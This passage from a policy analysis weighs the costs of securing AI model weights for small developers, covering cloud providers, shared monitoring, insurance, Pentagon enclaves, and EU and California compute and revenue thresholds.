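| Lighter legal duties | Whoever suffers if a breach follows | Customers rely on security that nobody has checked |

Renting computers from a cloud provider is probably the best value for most small developers, because guards, locked buildings and specialised hardware have high fixed costs. The developer still has to manage its own accounts, and an attacker with a stolen password can bypass the provider's guards. The developer is also exposed to the provider's outages. In October 2025 an outage at Amazon Web Services disrupted thousands of organisations and Microsoft's cloud had a global outage, though neither was caused by an attack. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, so a start-up may be storing its weights with a competitor. Confidential computing could reduce the risk of the provider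 accessing them.

Shared monitoring reduces the cost per employee most. If twenty 50-person companies share the $1 million post, each pays $50,000, or $1,000 per employee. Many businesses already buy something similar. In the British survey, DSIT found that 70% of medium businesses used outside security providers, the highest share of any size group. Large businesses may rely more on their own staff, and micro businesses may not be able to afford a provider.

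A provider shared by twenty companies is worth attacking because it has access to all of them. The Pentagon's rules address this danger by treating an outside provider that handles protected information as part of the contractor's own systems, which assessors then examine. A general provider also won't be able to tell whether a change to a training program is sabotage, so small developers would need one that understands machine learning, or an arrangement with trusted researchers at another company.

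Insurance can spread the cost of investigators, lawyers and lost business, but it can't prevent a theft or make a stolen technique secret again. The advice that comes with a policy may be worth more than the cover. One manager in the British survey, who handled security alone at a medium-sized business, said the business had bought insurance mainly for the professional guidance. About 47% of British businesses had some cyber insurance, usually as part of a wider policy. Of those without it, 39% hadn't known it existed, while 19% said it was too expensive.

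Government help is cheapest when many organisations can use the same resources. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked an open collection of trusted AI security tools, guidance and teaching materials as the most cost-effective project. Start-ups would not each have to write their own rules, but their staff would still have to read and apply the material. FBI offices will also brief AI developers on the specific threats to their companies, according to Axios.

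Britain offers a basic security certificate called Cyber Essentials, and in February 2026 the government began a campaign urging small firms to use the scheme (Computer Weekly, 2026). Before the campaign, 12% of small businesses in the survey held the certificate, up from 5% a year earlier, while 35% of large businesses held it. A voluntary scheme may therefore mostly reach organisations that already have staff to deal with it.

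Free help can also fail to cover the main expense. The Pentagon doesn't charge for its Level 3 assessments, but it estimates a small contractor's assessment costs at $12,802 over three years, compared with $4.2 million for the engineering. Even a company that got all its assessment work free would save about 0.3%.

A small developer can reduce its costs on its own by strictly protecting only part of its network. The Pentagon lets contractors keep sensitive information in an *enclave*, a separate part of the network, and have only that part assessed. A start-up could keep its adapted weights in an enclave, so that most of its staff would not have to work under the strict rules. The US Small Business Administration's advocacy office asked the Pentagon to explain how to build enclaves. The Pentagon declined because each company's systems are different, it said, so a small company is left to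 hire a consultant to find out how.

### Where the law draws the line

Laws on AI security mostly exempt smaller developers, but the laws differ in how they measure size. The European Union's code of practice applies its security commitments to models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, whatever its developer's revenue. The Act also calls for simpler ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply.

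Under California's SB 53, a company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It must publish its approach to securing unreleased weights only if it and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

Reaching the computing thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ calculations costs about $14 million and $140 million respectively, if a chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up can therefore fall under the European commitments before it has sold anything. In California, a start-up could spend $140 million on a model and still not have to publish its plans for protecting the weights, because it has little revenue. The model's appeal to a thief would depend on its abilities rather than the company's sales.

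Neither threshold covers a data contractor or a university group that trains no large models, so the law can apply to them only through the developer they work for. The Pentagon takes this approach by requiring subcontractors that handle protected information to meet a security level too. A rule for writing these requirements into contracts has been in force since 10 November 2025 (Department of Defense, 2025).

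### Whether strict rules entrench large companies

Critics of strict rules argue that fixed costs protect the companies that can already afford them. Businesses that commented on the Pentagon's plans predicted that the expense would drive many small firms out of defence work. The advocacy office also relayed fears that small firms would be assessed last if there were too few assessors. A delay could hurt a start-up even if the assessment were free. These commenters had an interest in lighter rules, and their predictions don't measure how many firms left.

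The department refused to exempt companies by size. It argued that information is just as valuable when a smaller company holds it, and that protecting one document takes the same measures as protecting many. It said a small business that can't meet the standard shouldn't receive the information. This argument is strong when applied to model weights, which are equally useful to a thief whichever company they are stolen from. Exempting a small company that holds a dangerous model would also show attackers where protection is likely to be weaker.

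Whether security costs entrench large companies depends on what else a company has to pay for. The Pentagon estimates that advanced security costs $4.2 million, which would add 3% to the cost of a $140 million training run. At that price, security is a much smaller barrier to a new frontier company than computing power, although SL4 or SL5 could cost far more. But a start-up that adapts public models on $3 million a year would have to spend almost half of three years' budget on the same security. Requiring it to do so would probably put it out of business, and would protect little that an attacker wants.

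A threshold based on what an organisation holds would therefore do less damage than one based on revenue or staff. It could cover anyone with the weights of a highly capable model, including a start-up without customers, and leave out a larger company that only adapts public models. The difficult cases are small suppliers that have valuable access but no valuable assets of their own. Making the large developer responsible for them is fairer than exempting them or making them pay to meet the full standard, since the developer chose to give them access and would lose most from a breach. Some developers would respond by using only large suppliers, so this rule could entrench big companies too.

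Any rule also needs a way to check compliance. The Pentagon relied for years on contractors' own assurances and found that many hadn't done what they promised. Outside assessment fixes that, but its cost falls less than other compliance costs as companies get smaller. A government could instead inspect small developers at random. If it paid for the inspections and chose one company in ten each cycle, the average cost of a $100,000 assessment would drop to $10,000 per company, and every company would still have a reason to comply if the penalties were large enough. The Pentagon rejected a similar idea for its contractors because it thought this would effectively keep the system that had already failed. For start-ups that hold no dangerous models, the savings may justify the risk that some won't comply.
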